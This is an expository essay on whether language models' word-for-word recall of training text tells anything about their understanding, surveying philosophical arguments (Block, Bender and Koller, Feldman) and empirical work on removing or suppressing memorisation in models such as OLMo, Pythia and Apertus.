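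On the same assumptions, an hour-long test with 100 sentences has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible versions. The programmers could save space by storing a branching tree with only one reply to each remark. Only the judge's 50 sentences would then vary, but the tree would still have 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) also conclude that models are not literally Block's machine. They cite evidence that models produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

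None of this refutes Block, because his argument is about what intelligence is and only requires the machine to be logically possible. But no real system can store the full table, so if one responds sensibly to a very wide range of new remarks, we can infer that it must have some more compact method.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed defining intelligence so that sensible responses count only if the system produces them without an exponential growth in the amount of searching. Block replied that this concedes his main point, since it sets a condition on the internal process. He also doubted that the condition was enough. A computer might predict what a person would type by calculating the movements of every particle in the person's body. It would need no table of conversations, but Block thinks it would only be calculating these movements, not thinking. He admits that he only sketches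 the argument for this.

### Partial lookup and shallow patterns

A critic can drop the claim that models store a full table and argue instead that they combine some stored text with simple rules. Block himself suggested that a machine with a few stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" could do as well in the test as most people, who get bored and misread things. His example was ELIZA, a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. When a user mentioned their father, it might respond, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The program could fit in about 200 lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

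Short fragments need far less storage than whole replies. A large computer could store all 2.5 billion possible pairs from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and most longer combinations never occur in real text. A system could join common fragments and fill in names from the prompt, as models do with the genealogy site's template. Even this simple method would produce many new sentences.

Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated version of this position, in which models interpolate between memorised examples. Such a model does well on tasks similar enough to its training data but becomes unreliable on others. The altered riddles and puzzles support this view, because models often gave the familiar answer even though the question had changed.

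The weakest part of this argument is the claim that models produce the rest of their output "in the same way". This is trivially true in that a model always computes probabilities and a program then picks a token, but different internal processes can produce those probabilities. Even recalling training text exactly and copying text from the prompt involve different processes.

Millière and Buckner call a related mistake the "redescription fallacy". People commit it when they argue that because developers train models to predict tokens, models do nothing else and so cannot reason. This argument mistakes the goal of training for a full description of the resulting model. It also leaves out the later stages of training, in which developers adjust models to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

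Søgaard objects more directly. Models are too small to memorise all their training data, so they have to guess much of it, and he argues that this guessing requires semantics. By semantics he means at least a grasp of how pieces of text relate to each other, such as knowing that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. He argues that anyone who denies that models have even this must hold that they have memorised every inference they make, which is implausible because they also handle text they have never seen.

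The first step of this argument is sound, since a model with limited memory must rely on regularities. The second step needs more support, because those regularities could be shallow. A program that only counts which words tend to follow others can also guess the next word, and a model can continue a column of numbers without understanding what they measure.

The critic's best answer is therefore to say which regularities a model uses and predict where they will fail. Block points out that such tricks only postpone the explosion in the number of cases. If models rely on them, performance should fall as tasks become longer and less like the training data, which researchers can test. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest assuming partial lookup by default until the evidence rules it out, and compare a model to a student who may have found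 the answer key to a test online.

Partial lookup is very probably the right explanation for boilerplate and for many wrong answers to altered riddles. It is much less plausible for new mathematical results, because there is no existing answer to look up. A critic could still call the model's method a "pattern", but if the word covers every method that works, it no longer distinguishes models from people.

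### Arguments about meaning that do not depend on copying

Some critics would deny that models understand language even if no model had ever reproduced a sentence. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and understanding as the process of working out that intention. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation, because its training data contains the expressions but not the intentions.

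In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict one speaker's replies. Then it cuts the cable and replies in that person's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When the other speaker describes a catapult for coconuts, it can write "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages got that reply before. But it has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut, so it couldn't build the catapult. When a bear attacks the speaker, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful answer. Bender and Koller say that more messages would not help, because people always have new things to communicate and an octopus that relied on memory would need infinitely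 many stored replies.

The bear example no longer predicts how language models behave. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the question, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!", but current chatbots can give sensible advice. This does not refute the argument, which applies only to systems trained purely on form. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some meaning from text combined with other information, such as photographs, or from code that comes with tests of what it should do. Many current models are trained on images and on people's ratings of their answers, so it is unclear how far the argument still applies to them.

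Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend an argument that relies more heavily on intentions. They claim that words have a definite meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. In one of their examples, a woman called Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees an animal, when everyone else can see that it is sports equipment. Most people would judge her statement false, even though her listeners would naturally take her to mean the equipment. What she said therefore depends at least partly on what she intended. If a model produces the same sentence without any intention, nothing determines whether "bat" means the animal or the equipment.

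A common reply to Bender and Koller is that people can refer to things they have never encountered. Someone can talk about Aristotle, for example, by relying on how others use the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this but argue that intentions are still necessary. They argue that this applies to more than ambiguous words, because a speaker's intention also determines which language or dialect a word belongs to. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English.

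Both arguments imply that a completely original sentence from a model would lack meaning for the same reasons as a recited one. Evidence about how often models recite would therefore not strengthen or weaken either argument.

Some philosophers think that copying helps give a model's output meaning, and Millière and Buckner describe several such views. Pepp argues that a word can keep its reference through mechanical repetition, without any intention on the speaker's part. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model's output inherits meaning from the human writing it derives from. On these views, a recited sentence from *The Great Gatsby* can mean what it means in the book even if the model understands nothing. New names are harder to explain this way, because a model can make up a name for part of a picture it has drawn with typed characters, and that name has no earlier use from which to inherit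 a meaning.

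## The view that exact recall is compatible with understanding

Knowing one of Hamlet's speeches by heart doesn't reduce a scholar's understanding of it. Similarly, a language model might recite some texts and understand others, or even understand the ones it recites.

The modest form of this view is that word-for-word reproduction is no evidence for or against understanding. The ambitious form is that no system can learn well without memorising some of its training data, so we should expect some exact recall even from a model that understands a great deal. A good mathematical argument supports something close to the ambitious form, but it doesn't apply to most of the text that models reproduce word for word.

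### Rare cases and the need to memorise

Programs that classify photographs often give the recorded label for 95 to 100% of their training examples, including odd and mislabelled ones, even when they get only 50 to 80% of new photographs right, so they must have memorised many of the labels. The usual theory of learning treats this as a fault. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) tried to explain why the best programs of the time did it.

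Feldman counts a label as memorised if the program gets the example right after training on it but probably wouldn't have otherwise. This applies a counterfactual comparison to a label instead of a passage.

An example with invented numbers shows why a program might need to memorize some of its training data. Suppose it learns to name the birds in photographs from 1,000 examples. Ordinary pictures of common birds make up 40% of all photographs, and the program names these easily. The rest belong to many small categories, and the program can name the bird in such a category only if it has trained on an example from that category.

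| Category (invented figures) | Number of categories | Frequency of each | Seen exactly once in training | Accuracy gained by memorising those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon, such as a young gull in brown plumage | 300 | 1 in 1,000 | about 110 | 11 percentage points |
| Freak, such as a gull covered in paint | 300,000 | 1 in a million | about 300 | 0.03 percentage points |

Each uncommon category has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once in 1,000 examples, so about 110 of the 300 will. Memorising one of these labels lets the program get another 0.1% of future photographs right, so memorising all 110 raises its accuracy by 11 percentage points. Memorising the labels of the freak photographs adds almost nothing, because similar ones will hardly ever come up again.

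A single example doesn't show how common its category is, so the program can't distinguish the gull in brown plumage from the gull covered in paint. About 410 of its photographs are the only ones of their kind. To get the 11 points, it has to memorise all 410 labels, although nearly three quarters of them are useless.

Feldman proved a general version of this:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of single examples the program gets wrong)

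Here τ is the average share of future cases that belong to the same category as an example seen once. In the bird example it is about 0.00027, and multiplying by 410 gives the 11 points. Feldman also worked out a more realistic case with 50,000 categories and 50,000 examples, in which the second most common category is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones in their category, and a program that doesn't memorise them has an error rate about seven percentage points higher than necessary.

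The proof applies only when the program can't work out the label of a rare case from the other examples. If every gull had an unmistakable beak, the program could label them all with one rule about beaks instead of memorising individual gulls.

Some experiments support the theory. Feldman reports that removing memorised examples from image collections made programs significantly less accurate. Training methods that protect privacy by limiting what a program retains about any one example also reduce accuracy, from 92.8% to 82.7% on one standard set of images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first test of the theory on language tasks. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts both image and language studies in the theory's favour, but says it is unclear how far the results extend to more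 typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that memorised rare examples can also help a model deal with new combinations of them.

The argument so far concerns labels, which are much shorter than a page of a novel. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) extended it to whole examples in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* In one of their tasks, a stand-in for language modelling, each of many sources has its own random string of zeros and ones. The learner receives the beginning of a source's string, cut off at a random point and with some digits wrong. Later it has to predict one further digit from the same source, at a position it can't foresee. Because the digits are random, no rule can predict them, and the learner has to keep everything it received, including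 the errors. Brown and colleagues proved that any learner with close to the best possible accuracy must retain nearly all the information in a large share of its examples.

This is much closer to exact recall, but the result depends on two conditions. The sources must be independent, so that the learner can infer nothing about one string from another, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this is a big simplification of real language. Many sources must also appear only once. With as many examples as sources, about 37% of the examples are the only ones from their source. With enough extra examples, no source appears only once, and the proof no longer shows that the learner must keep individual examples.

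### Recited texts are mostly common ones

Huang and colleagues object that the texts language models recall word for word are "neither long-tail nor noisy". Feldman's argument concerns a learner that has to remember examples it saw only once, but models mostly recite texts that appeared many times in their training data, such as licences, Bible verses and famous novels. Pythia retained very little of a new passage after seeing it once. Feldman's argument may explain why a model retains an unusual name or date, but not why it can recite *Harry Potter*.

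A simpler argument applies to common texts. In the middle of a standard licence, the best prediction is the licence's exact wording, so a perfect predictor would have memorised it, whatever else it understood. Reciting is therefore part of predicting well, at least for texts that appear often.

But it doesn't make recitation necessary for anything else. When Lee and colleagues trained a model on data without duplicates, it recited far less and was no worse at predicting other text. Current models could probably also do without much of their exact recall. The ambitious claim is plausible for small pieces of information about rare cases but weak for long passages.

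### Storing a passage with fewer bits

Another argument linking recall to ability is that a model that predicts text well needs little extra capacity to memorize it. This differs from the argument that good prediction requires memory.

In information theory, the better a model predicts a text, the less extra information it has to store to reproduce that text exactly. A token that the model predicts with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/64 takes six. Suppose a weak model needs an average of six bits per token of ordinary prose and a better model needs three. The weak model then needs 300 bits to store a 50-token passage and the better one needs 150, so the better model can fit twice as many passages into the same space. Huang and colleagues used this reasoning to correctly predict that better models would recall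 longer passages.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. If that figure holds for much larger models, one with eight billion weights can store about 3.6 gigabytes. The eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 trained on about seven terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much. This ratio supports Søgaard's point that models are too small to memorise all their training data.

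The same arithmetic can separate memory from general ability. Morris and colleagues measure memorisation by counting how many fewer bits the tested model needs for a text than a strong reference model does. If the reference model needs 150 bits for a passage and the tested model needs 10, the tested model has memorised 140 bits of it. In one of their examples, a training text contains a question about the value of 2¹⁰⁰ and the 31-digit answer. A reference model that can do the multiplication needs hardly any bits for those digits, so a correct answer counts as almost no memorisation.

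Compression can't fully explain why better models recall more. The later versions of Pythia were also better at recalling shuffled passages, which knowledge of English does very little to compress. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a general method for storing arbitrary strings by training on web addresses, identification codes and digits of pi.

Compression does not require understanding. A zip program shrinks files by finding repeated strings of characters, without any information about what those strings mean.

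Memory and general ability can also interfere with each other. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained very small models on an invented language with 60 words and six-word sentences. A model that has learned nothing needs 35.44 bits to encode a sentence. The grammar allows two million sentences, so a model that has learned only the grammar needs 20.93 bits for each. If a model needs fewer bits than that for a sentence, the difference must come from memorizing particular word combinations.

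Early in training, the number of bits the models needed per sentence fell towards 20.93, both for sentences they had trained on and for sentences they hadn't. The models were learning the grammar before they memorised much. As training went on, the largest model needed fewer and fewer bits for the familiar sentences and more and more for the unfamiliar ones. By memorising, it was losing some of its knowledge of the grammar. Morris and colleagues had described the opposite order, in which models memorise until they reach capacity and only then start to generalise.

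The damage appeared in tiny models trained for up to a million steps, long after they had mastered the language, so we can't use it to estimate how much a commercial model loses by memorising the Bible. But it does show that enough memorisation can do harm.

### How far a recital shifts the odds

The modest claim does not depend on this theory. Suppose someone hears one of Hamlet's speeches, word for word, from the next room. The source could be a scholar, an actor who has learned the lines without understanding them, or a recording. Since all three can produce the speech, hearing it is weak evidence of which one is in the room.

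Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after = odds before × P(recital | understanding) ÷ P(recital | no understanding)

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a speaker who understands a speech recites it without a mistake, divided by the chance that a speaker who doesn't understand it does so. Suppose the first chance is 90% and the second is 95%, because the speaker who doesn't understand works like a recorder and doesn't forget. The ratio is then about 0.95. Someone who was 50% confident that the speaker understands would be 49% confident after hearing a perfect recitation.

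Morris and colleagues point out that a suitable prompt can make a language model output almost any string, so reproducing a text word for word isn't even firm evidence that the model memorized it.

Reciting a memorized answer can be evidence against understanding, though, as when a model answers an altered riddle with the solution to the original. Suppose a model would do this 5% of the time if it had understood the new question and 50% of the time if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.1, so the mistake lowers confidence that the model understood the question from 50% to 9%. It is weaker evidence about how the model handles questions that don't resemble a famous one.

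Discovering that a model recited an answer can also cancel earlier evidence that it understood. Suppose a model would write a correct proof 80% of the time if it understood the problem and 10% of the time if it didn't. If it writes one, confidence that it understands the problem rises from 50% to 89%. Then someone finds the same proof many times over in the training data. A model without understanding could have produced that proof almost as easily, so confidence drops back to about 50%. Critics of language models are right that recited answers aren't evidence of understanding, but the discovery only returns confidence to its level before the proof.

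A listener may learn more from mistakes than from a perfect performance. A worn recording has gaps and hiss, whereas a scholar who forgets a word is likely to substitute another with the same meaning. When researchers disabled the token heads in Llama 2, its copy of a Nabokov sentence turned into a paraphrase, which a recorder could not have produced. This is evidence only that the model had information about which phrases mean roughly the same, which is much less than following the novel requires.

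### Accounts on which models may understand

If reciting text shows so little about whether a model understands it, the case for understanding needs other evidence. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine what happens inside models. They mainly ask whether a model has internal states that represent the world, meaning states that can be accurate or inaccurate about it. They think the evidence for such states is quite strong, but they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires.

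They also discuss the objection that models only store answers and extend them with shallow shortcuts. They first reply that its force depends on what representation requires. If an internal state represents something simply by carrying information about it, a memorised fact qualifies. If representation requires reasoning with a model of the world, a system that only memorised would not qualify.

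Their second reply is that networks do more than memorise. They describe a network that learned addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first it got every training example right but did badly on other sums, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it had learned a general method and could do the other sums too. Another network learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The researchers left all the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of its training data, and the network played those games just as well as the rest.

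These networks were trained on a single task, so they show what training can produce, not what a chatbot does when it answers a question. The addition example also supports compatibility less well than it first seems to, because the network removed its memorised answers once it had the general method, so understanding, if that is the word for it, replaced memory instead of existing beside it. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves mention less favourable evidence, including a study suggesting that the Othello network chose its moves with thousands of narrow rules.

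Their remark about people fits the modest claim better. Someone who speaks no French could learn to pronounce a few French sentences by ear. We could ask whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them, but nobody would conclude that the speaker has no beliefs.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain how recitation and understanding could exist side by side in one model. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three levels of it:

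- **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of the same thing.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as the fact that Michael Jordan is a basketball player.
- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through one rule, as the addition network did when it stopped relying on memorised sums.

Simpler mechanisms that involve no understanding, including the recall of stored passages, lie beneath all three. Since a model can contain all of these at once, Beckmann and Queloz ask which mechanism it uses for a particular task. They think it's a mistake to ask whether language models as a class understand. A model could recite a licence from memory and use a general rule for the next request.

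Defenders of this view take their main example of a concept from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Researchers found a pattern of activity in it that appears in response to the Golden Gate Bridge's name, descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", text about the bridge in other languages, and pictures of it. A sceptic can answer that any good predictor of text about bridges will contain something that correlates with bridges, and that this doesn't show it has a concept of them, just as smoke correlates with fire without having a concept of it.

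Beckmann and Queloz accept that correlation isn't enough. They require the pattern to help cause what the model writes about the bridge and to help explain why the model succeeds. When researchers fixed the pattern's activity at ten times its normal maximum, the model brought every conversation round to the bridge and described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the pattern can drive the output, but weaker evidence about its role in ordinary use, because no ordinary prompt produces activity that strong.

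In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes a rival account in which understanding also comes in degrees. A system has more understanding the more compactly it captures the real regularities in its subject and the more reliably it predicts from them. A system that only memorised its examples would have none. Freeborn thinks that neural networks often do have some understanding, but in fragments that each work locally, with few general principles connecting them.

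Freeborn doesn't apply this description to language models. He thinks they need separate treatment, because one would first have to ask whether they understand language and then whether that gives them an understanding of the world. If the description does fit language models, it raises a difficulty for Beckmann and Queloz, who define understanding as seeing how things connect, since a patchwork of mechanisms connects things rather poorly. They concede that running so many different mechanisms in parallel makes models different from people.

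The two accounts differ on this point, but under both, storing a passage word for word does not add to a model's understanding or reduce whatever understanding it has of other things.

### How people recite

Human recitation seems to support the compatibility view, since actors, priests and schoolchildren often recite texts and no one doubts that they have minds. But human memory tends to lose wording faster than meaning, as the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs showed in 1967 in *Recognition Memory for Syntactic and Semantic Aspects of Connected Discourse*. She played people recorded passages, stopped the recording, and asked whether a sentence was the same as one they had heard. When she asked immediately, they noticed changes in both wording and meaning. After about half a minute more of the passage, they still noticed most changes in meaning but were close to guessing about the wording.

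People usually remember the gist of a text but not its exact words. Memorizing the words takes extra work, and far more if they can't follow the text, as with a song in an unfamiliar language. So when a person recites a text, that is evidence that they understand some of it, though an actor could have been coached to recite it by ear. If people who follow a page of verse are ten times as likely to manage to learn it as people who don't, hearing someone recite the page multiplies the odds that they follow it by ten.

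The same inference is much weaker for a language model. Pythia also retained ordinary text more easily than shuffled text, but familiar grammar and stock phrases could explain that difference even if the model had no grasp of what a passage is about.

In *The Model Cannot Hold*, a November 2026 essay on poetic and algorithmic memorisation, Sumner thinks that using the same word for both misleads people. "Memory" comes from the Latin *memor*, "mindful", and people who memorise a poem also have it in mind. Engineers use the term only for storing and retrieving data. Sumner notes that *The New York Times* put "memorization" in quotation marks in its complaint against OpenAI and cited only one paper in support, which was an attempt to work out what the word could mean for language models.

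A person who recites Shakespeare normally means to, and could say that the words are his. Models often recite text without being asked, as OLMo 3 did when given an empty prompt.

The most fundamental difference between human listeners and language models is probably what they gain from getting the words right. A listener wants to know what a speaker means and rarely needs the exact words afterwards. A model is trained to predict the exact next token, so the gist helps only as far as it improves that prediction. This may be why the Hubble model gained less usable knowledge from identical copies of a biography than from paraphrases.

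## Whether exact recall and reasoning use the same parts of the model

A language model uses one network for everything it writes, but reciting a licence and solving a logic puzzle might depend on different parts of that network. This matters because critics who treat copying as typical of language models assume that models produce the rest of their output the same way.

If researchers can remove a model's exact recall without weakening its reasoning, that assumption is wrong, at least for the kinds of reasoning they tested. If they can't remove one without damaging the other, the result is less conclusive. Reasoning might be a form of recall, as a critic would expect, or recall might draw on the model's general competence with language.

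The dependence can also run in only one direction, with recall needing general abilities that work without it. A pianist needs trained fingers to play a piece from memory, but can have trained fingers without having memorised that piece. Researchers therefore have to test for dependence in both directions.

### How much of a recalled passage comes from ordinary prediction

Huang and colleagues inserted passages into the training data of a small Pythia model. While the model was reproducing a passage, they replaced the list of numbers that one layer held for one token of the passage's opening with the list from the same position in an unrelated text, then checked whether the model still produced the next token of the passage. If it didn't, the next token depended on the opening token whose numbers they had replaced. They repeated this for every token of the opening and every layer.

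Only some of the recalled tokens depended on the passage's opening, though all of them should have if the opening retrieved a stored passage. The share that depended on it fell as the recitation went on. The other tokens often depended on nearby grammar. For example, a closing bracket depended on the opening one, and the object of a sentence depended on its verb. No single internal state contained the whole passage. The pattern was similar for passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorised in its original training.

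This suggests that a model stores information about some tokens of a passage and fills in the rest as it would in any other text. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, measured how unevenly the effect of exposure is spread. They compared the model with a reference model that knew the same kind of text but had trained less on the passages in question:

difference = log p(token, tested model) − log p(token, reference model)

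In a sentence that gives Alice's phone number, both models predict "is" after "phone number", so the difference there is close to zero. The difference is large only for the digits. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of tokens accounted for 30% to 89% of the total positive difference. A large difference at one token doesn't prove that the model is reciting, because useful learning can also cause it.

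Huang and colleagues also moved internal states from the model that had trained on the passages into a control model that hadn't. The control model could then produce the next one or two tokens of a passage, but almost never four. To find out whose weights were doing the work, the researchers compared two kinds of transplant for each component of a layer:

share = (success with input − success with neither) ÷ (success with output − success with neither)

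When the researchers transplanted a component's input, the control model had to do the calculation with its own weights, whereas transplanting the output gave it a result the other model had already calculated. For most components the share was above 50%, so weights that had never been adjusted to the passage could do more than half of the calculation. The share was around 30% for a few components in the lower layers, which probably store much of what is specific to the passage.

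The control model had only 160 million weights, and the competence it contributed was modest. A critic can accept all of these results and still deny that the model understands, since closing a bracket takes no understanding. But the results are evidence against the idea that recalled text sits in a separate store that the model plays back.

### Sorting weights by loss curvature

Testing the opposite dependence requires a way to remove recall in bulk. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, developed one and applied it to OLMo 2 7B. Their method relies on loss curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises after a particular combination of small changes to the weights, called a direction. A small change makes the predictions much worse in a high-curvature direction but makes little difference in a low-curvature one.

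For a single memorised passage, the curvature is very high in some directions, because reproducing the passage depends on precise settings. Those directions can be nearly flat when the curvature is averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a particular poem and zero for 999 other texts, while a direction involved in grammar has a curvature of 2 for all 1,000. The averages are 0.1 and 2. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove many memorised passages and keep what the model uses for most texts.

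The edit changes some of the model's weight matrices, which are tables of weights that turn one list of numbers into another. It has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of ordinary text through the model. Record the numbers that enter each matrix, and how the loss would respond to small changes in the numbers that leave it.
2. Split the matrix into components, each of which responds to one pattern in the incoming numbers and writes one pattern to the output.
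3. Estimate each component's average curvature by multiplying the strength of its input pattern in the text by the sensitivity of the loss to its output pattern.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, set the others to zero, and reassemble the matrix.

Merullo and colleagues did this to two matrices in each of three layers, out of 32. The edit doesn't require a list of passages to forget, although they used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit and how much to remove.

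Before the edit, memorised text and other text activated shared components to different degrees, and the method relies on this difference. In one layer, the flattest half of the components responded 23% more strongly to memorised text, and the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

### What the edited model could still do

The researchers tested recall on memorised passages they had set aside, giving the model 64 tokens and checking whether it reproduced the next 48. Exact recall fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a set of famous quotations, where the model had to supply only the last eight tokens, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Another method, which learns from a list of passages to forget, did nearly as well on the first set, at 6.0%, but the model could still complete 60% of the quotations.

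Other abilities suffered much less, though not equally:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions answered from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Facts answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Memorised passages and quotations | 3–16% |

The logical tasks included evaluating true-or-false expressions and applying the rules of an invented language similar to pig Latin. On the factual tasks, accuracy fell most for rarer kinds of facts. The model could still name most countries' largest cities, but its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

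In one arithmetic problem, the edited model used the right method but got the addition wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model correctly worked out 80 and 160, in the same words as the original model, and wrote down the sum 20 + 80 + 160. It then answered 220, while the original model answered 260. This is a selected example, and many of the edited model's other answers differed more from the original's.

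The edit also made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text, although the method was meant to spare general ability. The model's perplexity rose from 19.04 to 22.84, which means the probability it typically gave to the correct token fell from about 1 in 19 to 1 in 23.

The percentages in the table also come from tests that differ greatly in strictness, so the gap between 3% and 95% exaggerates how differently the edit affected recall and logic. A model that gets each token right 93% of the time reproduces a 48-token passage only about 3% of the time, so moderate damage can look like near-total forgetting. Strictness can't explain the whole gap, though, because the edited model also failed on five out of six quotations when it had to reproduce only eight tokens.

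A preserved score doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. Merullo and colleagues give a logic problem that the edited model got right and the original got wrong. The edited model wrongly evaluates "False or not (True)" as true, and reaches the correct answer only because of how it combines that result with the next term.

It's also unclear how much of the success is due to curvature. A simpler edit, which removes the smallest components of a matrix without measuring curvature, reduced recall to 3.0% on the passages and 17.5% on the quotations, and damaged prediction slightly less than the curvature method did. But in the version of OLMo 2 with one billion weights, the curvature method worked better on quotations, leaving 27.7% intact, compared with 39.6% for the simpler edit.

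Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a post by the researchers' company, relates the findings to AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's suggestion that models might work better with less knowledge, if developers could keep what he calls the "cognitive core". The results for logic and supplied texts fit this idea, but the losses in arithmetic suggest that the core would be hard to isolate, at least by this method.

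### Training a model not to recite

Another way to separate the two is to prevent exact recall from forming. The Swiss developers of Apertus, a family of open models with 8 and 70 billion weights, tried this on 15 trillion tokens of text. They describe it in a technical report, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). Instead of the ordinary loss, they used a version of the goldfish loss, which skips some of the tokens:

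loss = −(1 ÷ number of counted tokens) × sum of log p(token), over counted tokens only

The model still reads the skipped tokens, about one in 50, but is never trained to predict them. A fixed rule selects each skipped token based on the 50 tokens before it. Every identical copy of a passage therefore has the same gaps, so repeating the passage doesn't train the model to predict the missing tokens. A 500-token continuation would have about ten gaps. If the model had an even chance of guessing each one, it would guess all ten correctly about once in 1,000 attempts.

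To test the method, the developers added passages from out-of-copyright books to the training data up to 128 times. They then gave the models up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens they generated with the original. The overlap was about the same as for passages the models had never trained on. In the 70-billion-weight model, the longest matching run averaged about six tokens for passages repeated 128 times and five for unseen ones. Greedy decoding tended to produce loops, which can hide memorisation, but sampling produced normal text with equally little overlap.

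The goldfish loss may not be the only reason Apertus reproduced so little text word for word. If the copies were evenly spread, even the most repeated passages appeared only about once every 23 to 70 billion tokens. In the Hubble experiments, exact reproduction appeared at 16 copies in 100 billion tokens, or about one every six billion. A model as large as Apertus should need fewer copies than the Hubble models did, but nobody has trained a second Apertus with the ordinary loss to measure how much it would reproduce.

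The exceptions show that the models could still memorise. Of 10,672 test passages, they closely reproduced 22, all from works such as the Bible, the US Constitution, Shakespeare's plays and Keats's poems. Websites print these texts with different line breaks, and a single extra token changes which words the rule skips. A word skipped in one copy is then included in another, so the models learn the whole text from the copies combined.

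Apertus nonetheless has considerable general ability. The 70-billion-weight chat version solved 74.6% of a set of school mathematics problems and correctly answered 85% of a set of science questions. But it is weaker than some comparable models. On the same mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored 84.0% and OLMo 2 32B, with less than half as many weights as Apertus, scored 89.5%.

We can't attribute this gap to the goldfish loss, because Apertus was also trained on different data. Its developers left out websites that had opted out of AI training, and about 40% of the text was not in English. When they trained a model with three billion weights using the goldfish loss and several other changes, it needed 30–40% less text than a conventional model to reach the same training loss. The other changes could have hidden a disadvantage of the goldfish loss, but a large one seems unlikely.

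Apertus is therefore good evidence that a model can solve school mathematics problems without being able to recite most of the books it trained on. It doesn't show that a model could solve them without memorising anything, since the goldfish loss still lets it learn facts, phrases and sums.

### Recall that survives removal

A model that stops reciting a passage may still have it memorised. Huang and colleagues tested three ways to make a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, forget particular passages. One trained the model to be less likely to produce the passage, one adjusted a small set of weights, and one switched off individual neurons, the smallest units of the network. For each passage, they then tried about 1,000 variations of the original prompt. Some began or ended at a different point, and others replaced a word with a similar one.

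| Method | Matching tokens, original prompt | Best result, shifted prompts | Best result, reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against the passage | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Adjusting selected weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Switching off neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For the two methods that retrained weights, the share of 50-token passages that someone could recover in full rose from 22% to 56%. Switching off neurons prevented recovery more effectively, but it often left the model repeating itself when given the altered prompts. Taking the best of 1,000 attempts makes recovery more likely, but anyone trying to extract a passage can do the same.

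Merullo and colleagues gave their edited model a similar test with shifted prompts, and the average match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have erased the memories, and they expect some would return with further training. Eichin and colleagues ended almost all recall in a Pythia model by zeroing a tiny share of its weights, but their edit may also have left memories that other prompts could trigger.

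More precise methods can also leave memorized text recoverable. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, changed what selected neurons contribute to the output instead of switching them off. They made at most five changes for each of 634 passages that OLMo 7B could reproduce closely. Twenty-one attempts with different ways of choosing tokens still recovered 24% of the passages, compared with 32% after using the closest earlier method. They describe the result as suppression and don't claim that the information is gone.

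No direct replication of the curvature edit on another family of models seems to have appeared by late 2026. In the closest follow-up, *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) used a different method. They looked for attention heads that a model could lose without getting worse at predicting Wikipedia articles, and didn't select them for any connection with memorised text. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, they could switch off 729 of 1,200 heads. Exact recall fell by 91.5%, while perplexity on other Wikipedia articles improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Switching off the same number of heads at random raised perplexity to 146.82.

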